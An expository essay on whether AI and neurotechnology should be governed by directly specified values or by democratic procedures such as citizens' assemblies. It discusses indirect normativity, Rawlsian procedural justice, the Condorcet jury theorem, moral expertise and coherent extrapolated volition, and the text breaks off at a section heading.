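# Specifying Democratic Procedures Instead of Fixed Values for Governing AI and Neurotechnology

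## Fixed values and procedures as targets

The *target* in governing a powerful technology is what the technology, or the rules around it, should conform to. A company or a legislature can set the target by writing down particular values or rules, or it can specify a procedure, such as a referendum or a citizens' assembly, and take whatever result it produces as the target. This choice arises for artificial intelligence (AI), where a few developers write the principles their systems follow in answering very large numbers of people, and for neurotechnology, devices that record or alter nervous system activity. Proposals to specify a procedure usually start from *reasonable disagreement*, the moral disagreement that persists among informed people who argue in good faith.

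Suppose a man asks an AI assistant for help with his terminally ill mother, who wants to travel to a country where assisted dying is legal, which it isn't where they live. He wants to know what the foreign law requires, which papers she needs and what the trip will cost. Some people would find a refusal cruel. Others think a company's software should have no part in such a trip, and some would want to know why the son is asking instead of his mother.

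A developer can write a fixed rule for requests about assisted dying, such as that the assistant does not help anyone arrange an assisted death and offers information about palliative care instead. Alternatively, the rule can specify whose deliberation settles the matter. For example, the assistant could follow the latest decision of 100 adults chosen by lottery from the countries where the product is sold, who vote after hearing from doctors, disability groups and bereaved relatives. This second rule contains no position on assisted dying, but the developer still made many other choices directly, such as the number of adults, the countries they come from and who picks the doctors.

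In both cases the engineers apply a written text, because the panel's decision has to reach them in some form. The written principles or rules that a procedure produces are its *specification*. Under the first rule, the text is itself the target, so an objector can only argue that the developer should have written something else. Under the second, the text is a record of what the panel decided, so it is wrong if it misstates that decision, and it stops applying when a later panel decides otherwise.

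### Direct specification and indirect normativity

*Direct specification* means writing particular values or rules into a system or a law in advance. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are the standard example, and John Danaher criticizes the first of them in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014). The law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. People come to harm all the time, so a robot that took the second half literally would have to look for ways to prevent all of it, and the safest policy might be to put everyone into an induced coma. Danaher grants that a programmer might fix this by defining harm to include comas, but says that each such patch leaves the vagueness elsewhere untouched. He also says that every known moral rule has counterexamples, cases in which following it leads to something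 most people find plainly wrong. Humans usually stop following the rule at that point because they share intuitions that it leaves out, which a machine may lack.

The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 14* offer a fair reply, which is that the well-known failures show what a few people produce in a little time, and nobody knows what a thousand researchers could write in a decade. Pessimists answer that value is fragile, so a nearly correct specification could be as useless as a phone number with one wrong digit. How far this is true is still disputed.

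Danaher compares the programmer with the drafter of a statute, who also cannot foresee every application. Statutes still work tolerably well, partly because courts decide the cases that the drafter missed. The rule on assisted dying would need similar help from the start, for example to decide whether translating a letter from the foreign clinic counts as arranging a death. So even a developer who prefers direct specification needs some procedure for the cases it doesn't settle, and has to decide how much to leave to that procedure.

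*Indirect normativity* means defining the values a system should follow as whatever a stated process would yield. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), especially chapter 13, popularized the term, though Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry *Indirect normativity* lists a 2012 post by Paul Christiano with the phrase in its title. Bostrom had in mind a machine far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. People would state an abstract condition that any acceptable standard must meet, and the machine would look for a concrete standard that meets it. The best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which refers to what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer.

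A machine's goal can be to carry out such a process or to achieve whatever the process would recommend. In the second case, the machine may estimate the recommendation by any suitable means. A commenter on *Superintelligence 14* preferred the second goal, partly because carrying out the process might itself cause harm if it involved simulating people.

A panel of citizens fits the definition, except that people carry out the process and the machine receives the result. It also raises one of Danaher's worries, that when everything depends on the procedure, a small error in it could be devastating, particularly if the machine has a decisive advantage over the people who built it. Such an error is less dangerous in an assistant that its developer can retrain next month.

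### Choosing constraints and making a system follow them

A fixed value or a procedure has an effect only once engineers can make a system conform to it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides alignment, the task of getting AI to act in line with human values, into two problems. The *technical problem* is how to encode values so that a system reliably does what it ought to do. The *normative problem* is which values, if any, to encode.

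Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, work with the same division and break the normative problem into steps. For each situation, somebody has to identify the relevant reasons, measure their strength, and combine them into an overall verdict. Only some of these reasons are moral. The son's request also involves the law of two countries and ordinary norms about how to talk to someone whose mother is dying. People disagree about each of these, and also about whether, for example, a legal reason can ever outweigh a moral one.

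Either experts or the public can carry out the steps of a procedure. Steingrüber and Baum call an approach *epistocratic* if it consults philosophical theories or defers to people identified as experts on values, and *democratic* if the people affected by the system decide. Choosing between these is separate from choosing whether to use a procedure. Asking a committee of ethicists and asking 100 citizens are both procedures, and neither specifies a position on assisted dying.

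Steingrüber and Baum assign two training techniques to the technical problem, though both are often taken for answers to the normative problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. In constitutional AI, a method from the developer Anthropic, training relies on a list of principles in ordinary language, which a model uses to criticise and judge answers. Human feedback conveys constraints implicitly, through many individual judgements, while a constitution lists them explicitly, but neither technique determines what the constraints should be. The raters who choose between a reply that answers the son's questions and one that gently declines could be medical ethicists or a random sample of the public. The principles could come from philosophers or from a public vote, as in Anthropic's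 experiment Collective Constitutional AI. A developer can also use either technique to instil a fixed rule of its own, by writing the list itself or by telling the raters what to reward.

Steingrüber and Baum make this argument against Schuster and Kilov, who objected that existing democratic proposals all rely on undemocratic procedures. Their answer seems logically right. But in practice, a company that hires whichever raters are available has decided part of the normative problem without ever considering it, and its critics have good reason to ask who the raters were.

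Gabriel finds the same gap in methods that infer values from behaviour. A machine can watch a moral expert, or extract preferences from records of what many people do, without anyone having to write down a principle. But somebody still has to choose the expert and decide whose behaviour goes into the data, including whether to count people who are manifestly unethical. What people do or believe may also be mistaken, so no amount of such data is enough to establish what a system ought to do.

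The two problems are probably not independent. Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", the view that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load any values they like later. An agent that learns by maximising a numerical reward has much the same structure as act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Rights forbid doing certain things to a person however large the total benefit, and they may be hard to guarantee in a system that learns by optimisation. If that is right, a panel that decided "never do this, whatever the gain" might give engineers a harder job than a panel that listed considerations to weigh. Gabriel was writing in 2020 about reward-maximising agents. Constitutional AI makes a right much easier to state, but whether the model respects it in every case is still a technical question.

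### Three ways for a result to be right

People who dislike the answer a procedure produces will ask why they should accept it. In section 14 of *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher John Rawls distinguished three relations between a procedure and the justice of its outcome. *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, gives his examples.

In the first, two people divide a cake by having one cut it and the other choose a piece. The cutter has reason to make two pieces that she values equally, since she may end up with either. The chooser takes whichever he values more, so each gets at least half by their own estimate. This is *perfect* procedural justice because there is a standard of fairness apart from the procedure, and the procedure guarantees an outcome that meets it.

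A criminal trial also has an outside standard of justice, which is to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. But no set of rules for evidence and juries achieves that every time, so Rawls calls the trial a case of *imperfect* procedural justice. A fair bet, such as a lottery, is a case of *pure* procedural justice. No outside standard determines who should win. If every ticket had an equal chance, the draw itself makes the outcome just.

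The three models have different consequences for the panel on assisted dying. If the panel's procedure were perfect, there would be a correct reply to the son and the panel would be certain to find it, so nobody would have grounds to reject the decision. Hardly anyone would claim that a procedure is perfect for a contested moral question, and confirming it would require already knowing the correct replies.

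If the procedure is imperfect, the panel resembles a jury, and its decision is fallible evidence about the correct reply. A critic can accept that the panel ran flawlessly and still say that it reached the wrong answer on assisted dying. The developer therefore has reason to keep some way of reviewing the panel's decisions, and to abandon the panel if another method, perhaps a committee of experts, proves to be right more often.

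If the procedure is pure, no answer is correct beforehand, so a critic has to find fault with how the panel was run. Perhaps the lottery missed people without a fixed address, or the *convener*, the body that set up the panel and framed its question, picked witnesses to suit itself. Such faults do more damage here than in a trial, because a badly run trial may still convict the right person, but a pure procedure run unfairly has no just result. The pure model also has the awkward implication that any result is right if the process was fair. Someone who believes that no vote could make torture permissible has already rejected the model for that question.

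Which model fits is disputed. Gabriel argues that the central task is to find fair processes for choosing values rather than to identify the true moral theory. This favours the pure model but does not require it, because one can seek a fair process just because people will not agree about the truth. Steingrüber and Baum point out that people are uncertain whether such a truth exists. A convener facing that uncertainty cannot know whether its process resembles a trial or a lottery, so it has reason to protect both the quality of what the panel hears and the fairness of how members are selected.

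### Deliberation, sortition and mini-publics

Most proposals of this kind add *deliberation* to a fair procedure, so that people exchange reasons and may change their minds before they decide. A lottery would also be fair in a way, but nobody proposes to settle assisted dying with one. *Deliberative democracy* is the view that collective decisions get their authority at least partly from people reasoning together as equals, and that counting votes is not enough on its own.

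A whole population can hardly deliberate together on every question, so organisers often convene a *mini-public*, a small body of citizens that learns about an issue, discusses it and makes recommendations. Citizens' assemblies are the best-known form. Members are usually chosen by *sortition*, which means selection by lot. Today this tends to have two stages. Organisers invite a large random sample, then draw the final group from those who accept, so that it matches the population on traits such as age, sex, region and education. The second stage is necessary because people who agree to spend several weekends on public policy are not typical of those invited.

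Sortition determines who takes part but not how they reach a conclusion. A mini-public can end with a vote, a consensus text or a report that lists the disagreements. Public involvement alone does not make a procedure democratic. Steingrüber and Baum name voting, sortition and deliberation as suitable if done correctly, and contrast them with a knockout bowling tournament, which is open to everyone but would be a poor way to choose an AI's values. They also contrast them with a debating contest. This comparison is more troubling, because a deliberation dominated by its most fluent speakers is not very different from such a contest.

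### Neurotechnology, and the two things a procedure can govern

Surgeons already treat the tremor of Parkinson's disease with implanted electrodes that stimulate areas deep in the brain, an established medical use of neurotechnology. Brain-computer interfaces, which turn neural signals into commands, can let a paralysed person move a cursor or produce words. Consumers can buy headsets that pick up electrical activity through the scalp and, according to their makers, track sleep or attention. These technologies raise questions about values. Who may keep or sell the recordings? May an employer require a lorry driver to wear a headset that detects drowsiness? If stimulation lifts a patient's mood but also changes what she wants, should her earlier or her present wishes decide the settings? Some advocates answer such questions with a list of new rights, called neurorights, which is another form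 of direct specification.

A procedure for questions like these would mostly produce public rules for a technology, such as a statute, a licensing condition or a standard for consent. These differ from an AI system's own principles, which the developer instils by training and which shape every answer before anyone can complain about it. Public rules bind companies and users, and inspectors and courts enforce them with penalties, often after the event. A company can quickly adopt a panel's principles for its own product, but a public rule needs a legislature or regulator with the power to make it. A law also covers everyone in its territory, while an AI system's principles cover the people who deal with that product.

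The same 100 adults could be asked how one assistant should behave or what the law should require of every assistant, and their answers might differ. A member might want this particular assistant to decline the son's request, because she does not trust software to notice a frightened parent, and still oppose a law that makes every assistant decline. Before the first witness speaks, the convener therefore has to tell the panel which question it is deciding.

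## Deciding whether to specify a procedure

A citizens' panel costs more and takes longer than a written rule, so a developer needs a reason to set one up. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of reason people can have for accepting what an AI system does. A *moral-epistemic* reason is that the system is probably right. Most patients defer to a surgeon for this kind of reason. A *political* reason is that the system's behaviour comes from a democratic procedure with *legitimacy*, the property that makes it permissible to impose a decision on people who disagree with it. This is the kind of reason that leads voters to accept an election their party lost, even if they think the winners' policies are wrong.

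These reasons matter more when one set of rules applies widely. Some human drivers would endanger a pedestrian to protect their passengers and others would not, so a pedestrian's risk depends partly on who is driving. If most cars ran software that put passengers first, pedestrians would face the same disadvantage on every road. Similarly, a developer's rule against discussing assisted dying affects everyone who asks its AI assistant about it, whereas a doctor who won't discuss it affects only her own patients.

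### Fair principles in place of true ones

Gabriel argues for a fair process because even someone who had found the true moral theory could probably not end reasonable disagreement by evidence and argument alone. If she built the theory into a powerful AI system anyway, she would be imposing it on the people who still disagreed. Gabriel also doubts that anyone has found the true theory, because each of the main Western candidates either has strongly counterintuitive implications in some known cases or leaves a great deal undetermined. He therefore looks for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could each endorse.

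This only requires people to agree on principles for one subject, and they can agree for different reasons, which Rawls called an *overlapping consensus*. A Catholic and an atheist might both accept that an assistant must never press a sick person to consider dying, one because she thinks life is sacred and the other because he thinks the decision belongs to the patient.

Gabriel describes three routes to fair principles. One is to look for principles that people already share. A developer could start with the principles of justice of the society where it sells the product, but some societies widely support oppressive practices, and a global technology may be hard to divide up by country. Gabriel therefore considers human rights, which have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. However, nearly everyone accepts a right not to suffer violence, but this right settles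 few of the questions that people put to an assistant. Rights to health care or education would give a designer more guidance, but fewer people accept them. Published codes of AI ethics have a similar problem. Gabriel cites a 2019 review by Jobin and colleagues, who found that 84 documents converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but diverged on what the principles mean and how to apply them. Private companies had produced the largest share of the codes, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

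Another route is Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or position in society, so they can't favour their own side. Gabriel thinks they would probably require AI to be safe and rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests that they would want opportunities for human control and would oppose large gaps between those who gain from the technology and those who lose. But they would need to know what kind of AI they were regulating, because they might choose different principles for a personal assistant and for a system that allocates welfare payments. In 2020 it was unclear which kinds of advanced AI would exist.

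The remaining option is to combine people's actual views fairly, using *social choice theory*, the study of how to turn individual judgements into a collective one. A system could continuously collect people's preferences and add them up, but individual preferences are often inconsistent, and adding them up does not account for whether the result distributes benefits justly. Alternatively, people could discuss and vote on the principles. Gabriel thinks this can make a decision legitimate because people have actively endorsed the principles. He adds that less powerful forms of AI may not need such endorsement.

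Only this last route requires anyone to convene a panel. A developer persuaded by Gabriel could copy a list of human rights into its assistant's principles and claim that the list is fair. That would be direct specification. So his argument shows that disagreement is a reason to care about fairness, but not that real people have to carry out the procedure.

A more serious worry is that a fair process can endorse grave injustices. Many past societies accepted them, and a well-run panel of their members might have approved them. Gabriel raises this problem and says that AI should not be tied too closely to present morality. Direct specification may not do better, because the person writing the rule usually belongs to the same society and shares its errors. A few reformers have recognised such errors before most people did, but a company would need some way to identify those reformers. Repeating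 a procedure regularly at least gives them further chances to persuade others.

### Making the result of a fair process the target

Many developers have used a short list of values instead. In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, saying that these criteria are "simple and memorable" and seem to capture most of what "we" want from aligned AI. *Desired behaviors*, an article on the emergence of ethics in machine learning, calls this justification circular. It also reports that OpenAI and DeepMind adopted variants of the list that replace honesty with truthfulness or correctness. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* describes how the crowdworkers who provide human feedback often rank answers by this list.

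*A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) raises the same two objections to this list and to aligning AI with human intentions. The first is that the list is incomplete, because it gives too little guidance to systems that work in many domains and deal with several parties at once. In the request about assisted dying, helping the son means telling him which papers his mother needs. Whether this is harmless depends on whether her death would harm her, which is what people disagree about. Honesty rules out lying to him about the foreign law but leaves open whether to volunteer information about palliative care. A developer who wants an answer has to add something to the list, and the list doesn't determine what to add.

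Gabriel and Keeling's other objection is that the operation of an AI system must be justifiable to the people it affects, who have different underlying beliefs about value. Other people have no reason to accept the criteria just because they capture most of what a developer wants. In this case, the people affected include the mother, who has not typed anything, as well as the son. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) had already described alignment as a relation among the AI agent, its user, its developer and society, and had asked who should choose the rules that settle their competing claims.

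Gabriel and Keeling propose instead aligning AI with principles produced by fair processes. They argue that this meets the standard of public justification, yields a fuller set of principles that can vary with context, and reveals overlooked forms of misalignment. For instance, an assistant that did everything its user intended might still be misaligned if it ignored other people's fair claims on it. Gabriel had also argued, in an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, that AI systems subject to egalitarian norms of justice must support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, especially for the worst-off, in addition to being publicly justified.

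In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) objects that agreement on a procedure leaves other sources of misalignment in place. Engineers train a system on measurable stand-ins for what people want, and these stand-ins may be poor. His main example is predictive policing, where software meant to reduce crime learns from arrest records. Arrests reflect where police have patrolled, so the software sends more police to the same districts, where they make more arrests, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. Even a fair vote to "reduce crime" would not prevent this. The public may also be unable to inspect the system well enough to notice the problem.

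These two points are correct, but they apply just as much to a rule that the developer wrote alone, so they don't favour direct specification. LaCroix also doubts that any real institution can be fully fair, because people with more power, expertise and information will have more influence over the procedure. This point is relevant to the choice. If he is right, calling the result fair may hide an imposition that would be easier to see if the developer had published its own rule. Gabriel and Keeling could accept this and say that procedures are fair to different degrees, but they would then need to say how fair a procedure must be before its result is the appropriate target.

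### The argument from coercion

Steingrüber and Baum argue that a developer that imposes values through AI faces a *justificatory gap*. Given reasonable disagreement, the developer can't be certain that its rule is correct, or even that there is one correct answer for everyone and a reliable way of finding it, so it can't justify the rule by demonstrating that it is correct. Defenders of democratic approaches hope to fill the gap with a political justification, which is that the people affected had a say in the rule.

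A gap in justification matters only if the rule does something to people that needs justifying. One possibility is that it gives the developer *authority* over them, which is the standing to create reasons for someone by issuing commands, as a teacher can for her pupils. But AI systems seldom command their users. A self-driving car that refuses to exceed a speed limit doesn't order the passenger to go slower; it just goes slower. Steingrüber and Baum therefore think that *coercion*, restricting people's freedom to act as they want, is the more pressing concern. Their example is an AI shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat because its rules forbid it. To turn such a case into an argument for democratic over epistocratic approaches, they say, one has to establish four propositions:

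1. It is possible to coerce people through an AI system's rules.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic approach can justify the coercion.
4. An epistocratic approach cannot prevent illegitimate coercion.

If the assistant's refusal to buy meat coerces the customer, whoever chose the assistant's rules is coercing her through it. Coercion can be indirect, as when someone controls his partner by limiting what she can do with her bank account, even when he isn't in the room. But whether the customer is coerced depends on her alternatives. If she can easily walk to a butcher or use another assistant, she is still free to buy meat, like a shopper whose local supermarket sells only vegan food. If shops accepted orders only through this assistant, or the law required people to use it, she would have no practical way round the refusal.

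This suggests that, instead of using panels, a government could make sure that several differently aligned assistants are always available, so that nobody's values bind a customer who rejects them. That works well for meat as long as customers have real alternatives. But several companies may sell assistants with nearly the same rules, as the spread of "helpful, honest, harmless" suggests, and Steingrüber and Baum call for safeguards against systems that are too uniformly aligned. Changing assistants may also be hard for someone whose current one holds years of her correspondence.

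More seriously, choice protects only the person who chooses. The son can look for an assistant that will help him plan the trip, but his mother did not choose it and may have doubts about going that she has not told him. Likewise, a pedestrian does not choose which car approaches her. A market in differently aligned cars could even put her at greater risk, because buyers might prefer cars that protect passengers.

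Suppose that the customer has no alternative, so the refusal does coerce her. A democrat can argue that this is unjustified because coercion always needs justification and moral uncertainty removes the most obvious one. Steingrüber and Baum notice that if we are so uncertain about values, it is strange to be confident that coercion is wrong unless someone justifies it. They suggest that uncertainty may be uneven, so that a person can be fairly sure about coercion and unsure about meat. This seems plausible, but it limits the argument, because a developer can be fairly sure of other things too, such as that its assistant should not help a customer poison her neighbour. In those cases there is little or no uncertainty for a procedure to resolve, so the argument supports a procedure only for contested rules.

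It is also uncertain whether a democratic approach could justify refusing to buy meat. Any vote or deliberation relies on normative assumptions, such as that votes should be equal, and these themselves need justifying. People who disagree deeply may also agree on very little. A group of vegetarians and meat-eaters could probably all accept that the assistant must not buy stolen meat or lie about what a sausage contains, but this doesn't settle whether it may buy an ordinary steak. If a majority then decides that it may not, the minority is again subject to a rule it rejects.

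Gabriel and Keeling face the same problem because they want principles that are both publicly justified and detailed enough to use, and each added detail gives somebody a new reason to object. A defender of voting can answer that people need not all endorse the result, because losing a fair vote is different from having no vote. Most people accept this about elections. But the justification then depends entirely on whether the procedure was fair, including who was allowed to vote on the customer's dinner.

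Finally, the democrat has to show that experts could not deal with the coercion themselves. An expert committee could support the same market in differently aligned assistants. It might also justify its rule in a way that allows for moral uncertainty, such as by maximising expected choiceworthiness. All four propositions of the argument from coercion have problems, though Steingrüber and Baum do not claim to have refuted it. They conclude that neither approach may be enough on its own and suggest hybrids. On their account, the coercion argument is most convincing for a contested rule in a system that people can't avoid.

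Johannes Himmelreich is more sceptical about public participation. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), he argues that the call to involve more people in more decisions about AI does not answer any real demand for legitimation. He also argues that participation duplicates existing institutions, uses many resources, creates its own moral blind spots and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it. He would rather improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive bodies that already take part in collective decisions.

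The charge of duplication is strong for public rules and weaker for an assistant's own principles. A legislature can already decide whether employers may record their drivers' brain activity, and a regulator can enforce the decision, so a new panel has to add something that they lack. A legislature may also limit what an assistant does, but it doesn't usually write the text that determines how the assistant answers the son. Himmelreich's concern about resources applies in both cases, because a developer or government that consults the public on hundreds of minor rules will use up money and attention that the few important ones need.

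### Whether crowds judge better

Someone who cares little about coercion may still want a democratic procedure because they think it produces better rules. Steingrüber and Baum consider two versions of this claim. One is that people know their own interests better than experts do. For example, a committee of healthy doctors might overlook a disabled patient's fear that others would expect her to choose death, while a panel with disabled members probably would not. Steingrüber and Baum reply that a proponent has to estimate how biased experts are, show that the public is not biased in the same way, and explain cases in which people seem to have voted against their own interests, such as Brexit.

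The other version is that crowds are more likely to find the correct answer, and it usually appeals to the *Condorcet jury theorem*. Suppose that a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each voter independently has a probability $p$ of choosing the correct one. For an odd number of voters $n$, the probability that the majority is correct is

$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

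Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ voters are right, and the sum covers every case in which they form a majority. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right in 21.6% of cases and exactly two in 43.2%, so the majority is right in 64.8%. As the group grows, $P$ rises towards 1 if $p$ is above one half and falls towards 0 if $p$ is below one half.

| Voters | Chance that each is right | Chance that the majority is right |
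|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 65% |
| 101 | 60% | about 98% |
| 9 | 75% | about 95% |
| 15 | 75% | about 98% |
| 101 | 45% | about 16% |
| 1,001 | 45% | under 0.1% |

A panel of 101 ordinary people can therefore outperform nine experts who are individually much better. But the theorem doesn't favour ordinary people as such. Steingrüber and Baum point out that experts can form a large electorate too, and fifteen of these experts would do as well as the panel.

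The rows for 45% show that when a panel is slightly worse than chance, adding members makes its majority less reliable. Schuster and Kilov give a case in which this could happen. Suppose that most people in a society believe it is right to endanger the old to protect the young, because their culture glorifies youth or values people for what they can still produce. If they are mistaken, polling more of them would make the majority more likely to give the wrong answer. Schuster and Kilov claim only that a reasonable person could think this belief is wrong, and that such a person would have no reason to trust the crowd on this question.

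Errors also need to be independent, and in a deliberating panel they rarely are, since the members hear the same witnesses and talk to each other. If a persuasive witness misleads a panel of 101 on a quarter of its questions, each member might have a 30% chance of being right on those questions and a 70% chance on the others, which still averages 60%. The majority will almost always be wrong on the questions where the witness misled the panel and right on the rest, so it is right about 75% of the time, instead of 98% with independent errors. Adding a thousand members who heard the same witness would not change this. If everyone copies one member, the panel is right only as often as she is, 60% of the time.

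Deliberation may still be worthwhile, because it can raise each member's chance of being right enough to outweigh the lost independence. Versions of the theorem with weaker assumptions also exist, but as Steingrüber and Baum say, anyone who relies on one has to show that its assumptions hold for the decision in question.

That is hard to show for a moral question, because nobody can measure $p$. Schuster and Kilov compare moral judgement with face recognition. People can label clear photographs correctly, and a system trained on those labels may then identify blurry photographs that no person could. Researchers can test this with blurry photographs of people whose identity they have confirmed by other means, but they have no comparable way to test a verdict on a controversial moral case. Delphi, a research system trained on many people's moral judgements, classified performing genocide as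 wrong but as okay "if it creates jobs". Everyone can see this mistake, but an equally bad mistake about organ allocation might go unnoticed because people already disagree about the answer.

The theorem also assumes that one of the answers is correct. Steingrüber and Baum see a tension between this assumption and the uncertainty that leads people to democratic approaches. Someone who doubts that there is a correct answer to whether the assistant should help the son cannot say that 100 adults are likely to find it. She could still defend the panel as pure procedural justice, but the jury theorem would not support that defence.

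Collecting a large number of judgements doesn't make a procedure legitimate. Schuster and Kilov describe a public that disagrees about whether a history of substance abuse should affect a patient's place on an organ waiting list. In a referendum, people would debate a stated policy, and each voter would know what she was voting for and how her vote counted. If a hospital instead trained a system on thousands of crowdsourced judgements about individual patients, nobody could debate the resulting policy beforehand, and no participant could tell how her answers had affected it. Schuster and Kilov conclude that crowdsourcing gives people neither a moral-epistemic nor a political reason to accept the system's decisions, and they extend the argument to training from human feedback and to constitutional AI.

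This is an argument against crowdsourcing opinions, and it supports using a panel that deliberates and votes on a text. But part of it also applies to panels. Schuster and Kilov say that someone could reasonably reject crowdsourcing because she thinks such decisions belong to deliberative democratic institutions. She might for the same reason reject a panel of 100 adults whom a company chose by lottery, and prefer to leave the decision to the parliament she helped elect.

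### Deferring to moral experts

If crowds can be systematically wrong, a developer might ask people who have thought harder about ethics. In *Aligning with ideal values* (2025), Riesen and Boespflug propose anchoring AI in moral expertise, a proposal that Steingrüber and Baum group with epistocratic approaches. The philosopher Peter Singer, whom Schuster and Kilov quote, argues that such expertise exists because a person who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has plenty of time to gather information and think, should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone who has neither. Most people would accept the same claim about tax law. Singer's argument is also consistent with the jury theorem, since a few people with a high $p$ can match a large crowd.

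The difficulty is identifying the experts. If two dermatologists disagree about a mole, a biopsy can show which is right. Philosophers disagree about individual cases, general principles and the nature of morality, and have no comparable test. Schuster and Kilov discuss MedEthEx, an early system that learned from a medical ethicist. She rated how strongly duties such as respect for autonomy applied in each scenario and said which response was right, and the system inferred a rule that accounted for her judgements. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. A developer using such a system for the request about assisted dying would have to pick one ethicist, probably one whose views the developer already found reasonable.

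Moral expertise can still be useful. An ethicist may reliably notice that an argument is invalid, or that a proposed rule would also forbid something nobody wants to forbid, and other people can check these points themselves. The doubt is about whether she also knows which answer is right when both sides have valid arguments and still disagree.

Experts can also decide without settling which moral theory is true. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend a rule called *maximise expected choiceworthiness*, which Steingrüber and Baum discuss as a rival to democratic justification. An option's *choiceworthiness* is the strength of the reasons for or against it under a given moral theory. The expert assigns each theory a probability of being true. For each option, the expert multiplies each theory's probability by the option's choiceworthiness under that theory and adds up the results, then chooses the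 option with the highest total. The rule applies the reasoning people use for risky bets to uncertainty about morality.

Suppose the expert considers two theories about the assistant that refuses to buy meat. Under the first, buying meat is seriously wrong, which she scores as -100, and refusing scores 0. Under the second, buying meat is fine and scores 0, but refusing disrespects the customer's freedom and scores -20. If she gives the first theory a probability of 20%, buying has an expected score of -20 and refusing -16, so the assistant should refuse. At 10%, the expected scores are -10 and -18, so it should buy the meat. The better choice changes at a probability of one in six.

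An expert who uses this method is not simply imposing the theory she likes best. If she sees a 20% chance that buying meat is wrong, she thinks it four times as likely that buying it is fine, but she still recommends refusing because of what is at stake if she is mistaken. The score of -20 already takes the customer's freedom into account. Steingrüber and Baum think that such a decision rule might provide a practical justification even though nobody can show that the resulting constraint is true. A democrat then has to criticise the rule or explain why a practical justification is the wrong kind.

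Gabriel gives the latter kind of explanation in response to a related proposal. Someone who assigns probabilities to moral theories still has to convince people who reasonably assign different ones. A customer who gives a 5% probability to the theory on which eating meat is wrong can apply the same rule and conclude that the assistant should buy her steak. She might also reject the scores, since there is no agreed scale for comparing wrongs across theories. The calculation shows what it is reasonable for the expert to do given her own uncertainty, but not why the customer should have to live with the expert's probabilities.

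## Choosing between an ideal procedure and an actual one

A developer who chooses to rely on a procedure must also decide whether anyone will carry it out. When the 100 adults hear witnesses on assisted dying and then vote, they are carrying out an *actual procedure*. An *ideal procedure* is hypothetical, such as the same adults voting after learning every relevant fact and thinking for as long as they liked. Nobody can hold that vote, so a person or a machine has to estimate its result. The best-known versions of indirect normativity use ideal procedures, partly because they were designed for machines that might be very good at making such estimates.

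### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond. Fred thinks it is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B, so giving him what he asks for would not help him. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is to take box A, from his *volition*, which is to have box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

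This case is easy because Fred lacks only one fact. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer and asks what he would want a superintelligent machine to do. Fred would need years of education, would have to answer moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask, and might become someone his present self would not recognise. To act on his volition, a machine needs a rule for using facts about his mind to predict what the changed Fred would want. Yudkowsky calls this rule the *dynamic*.

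He would apply it to everyone now alive, and the programmers would get no extra weight. The dynamic predicts what all these people would want under four conditions:

- They know more, as when Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- They think faster, which also covers thinking better. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes might see a simpler way after another week.
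- They are more like the people they wish they were. Fred wants to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is dangerous, when really he hates him. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it, so the dynamic leaves the killing out of his volition.
- They have grown up further together. The dynamic models people who argue with and influence each other, because nobody's views develop in a padded cell.

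Yudkowsky names three things that can make a volition hard to act on. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when he would refuse the banana if he had it and complain if he did not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present person. Suppose the mother who wants to travel abroad to die would change her mind as soon as someone explained that a palliative team could control her pain. Her volition is then at a short distance. If she would change her mind only after long education and argument, the distance is medium. At a long distance, she would find her own volition incomprehensible.

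The machine acts only where people's volitions *cohere*, meaning that many people strongly agree and few strongly disagree. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a clear and strong wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled wish of 60%. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about, especially when the volition is distant. For example, if our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, the machine might stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it should not fill everyone's life with them. When volitions are too unpredictable and muddled, the machine should leave the problem open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

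Yudkowsky expected humanity's wishes to be fairly coherent, because many quarrels depend on factual mistakes. He also argued that the opposed wishes of two peoples who hate each other cancel out, while the wishes of those who love everyone add up. His essay supports this conjecture only with such examples, and he accepts that humanity may turn out not to want anything coherent.

A revision to the essay, made two days after it was first written, treats coherent extrapolated volition as only a starting point, used to work out what procedure humanity would want and then replaced by that procedure. The replacement could be a legislature, a constitution or something nobody has thought of. The revised essay therefore no longer treats its rules for weighing agreement as a fixed part of the design, since a rule that demands compromise is hard to remove if removing it also requires compromise.

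### What one person would write down

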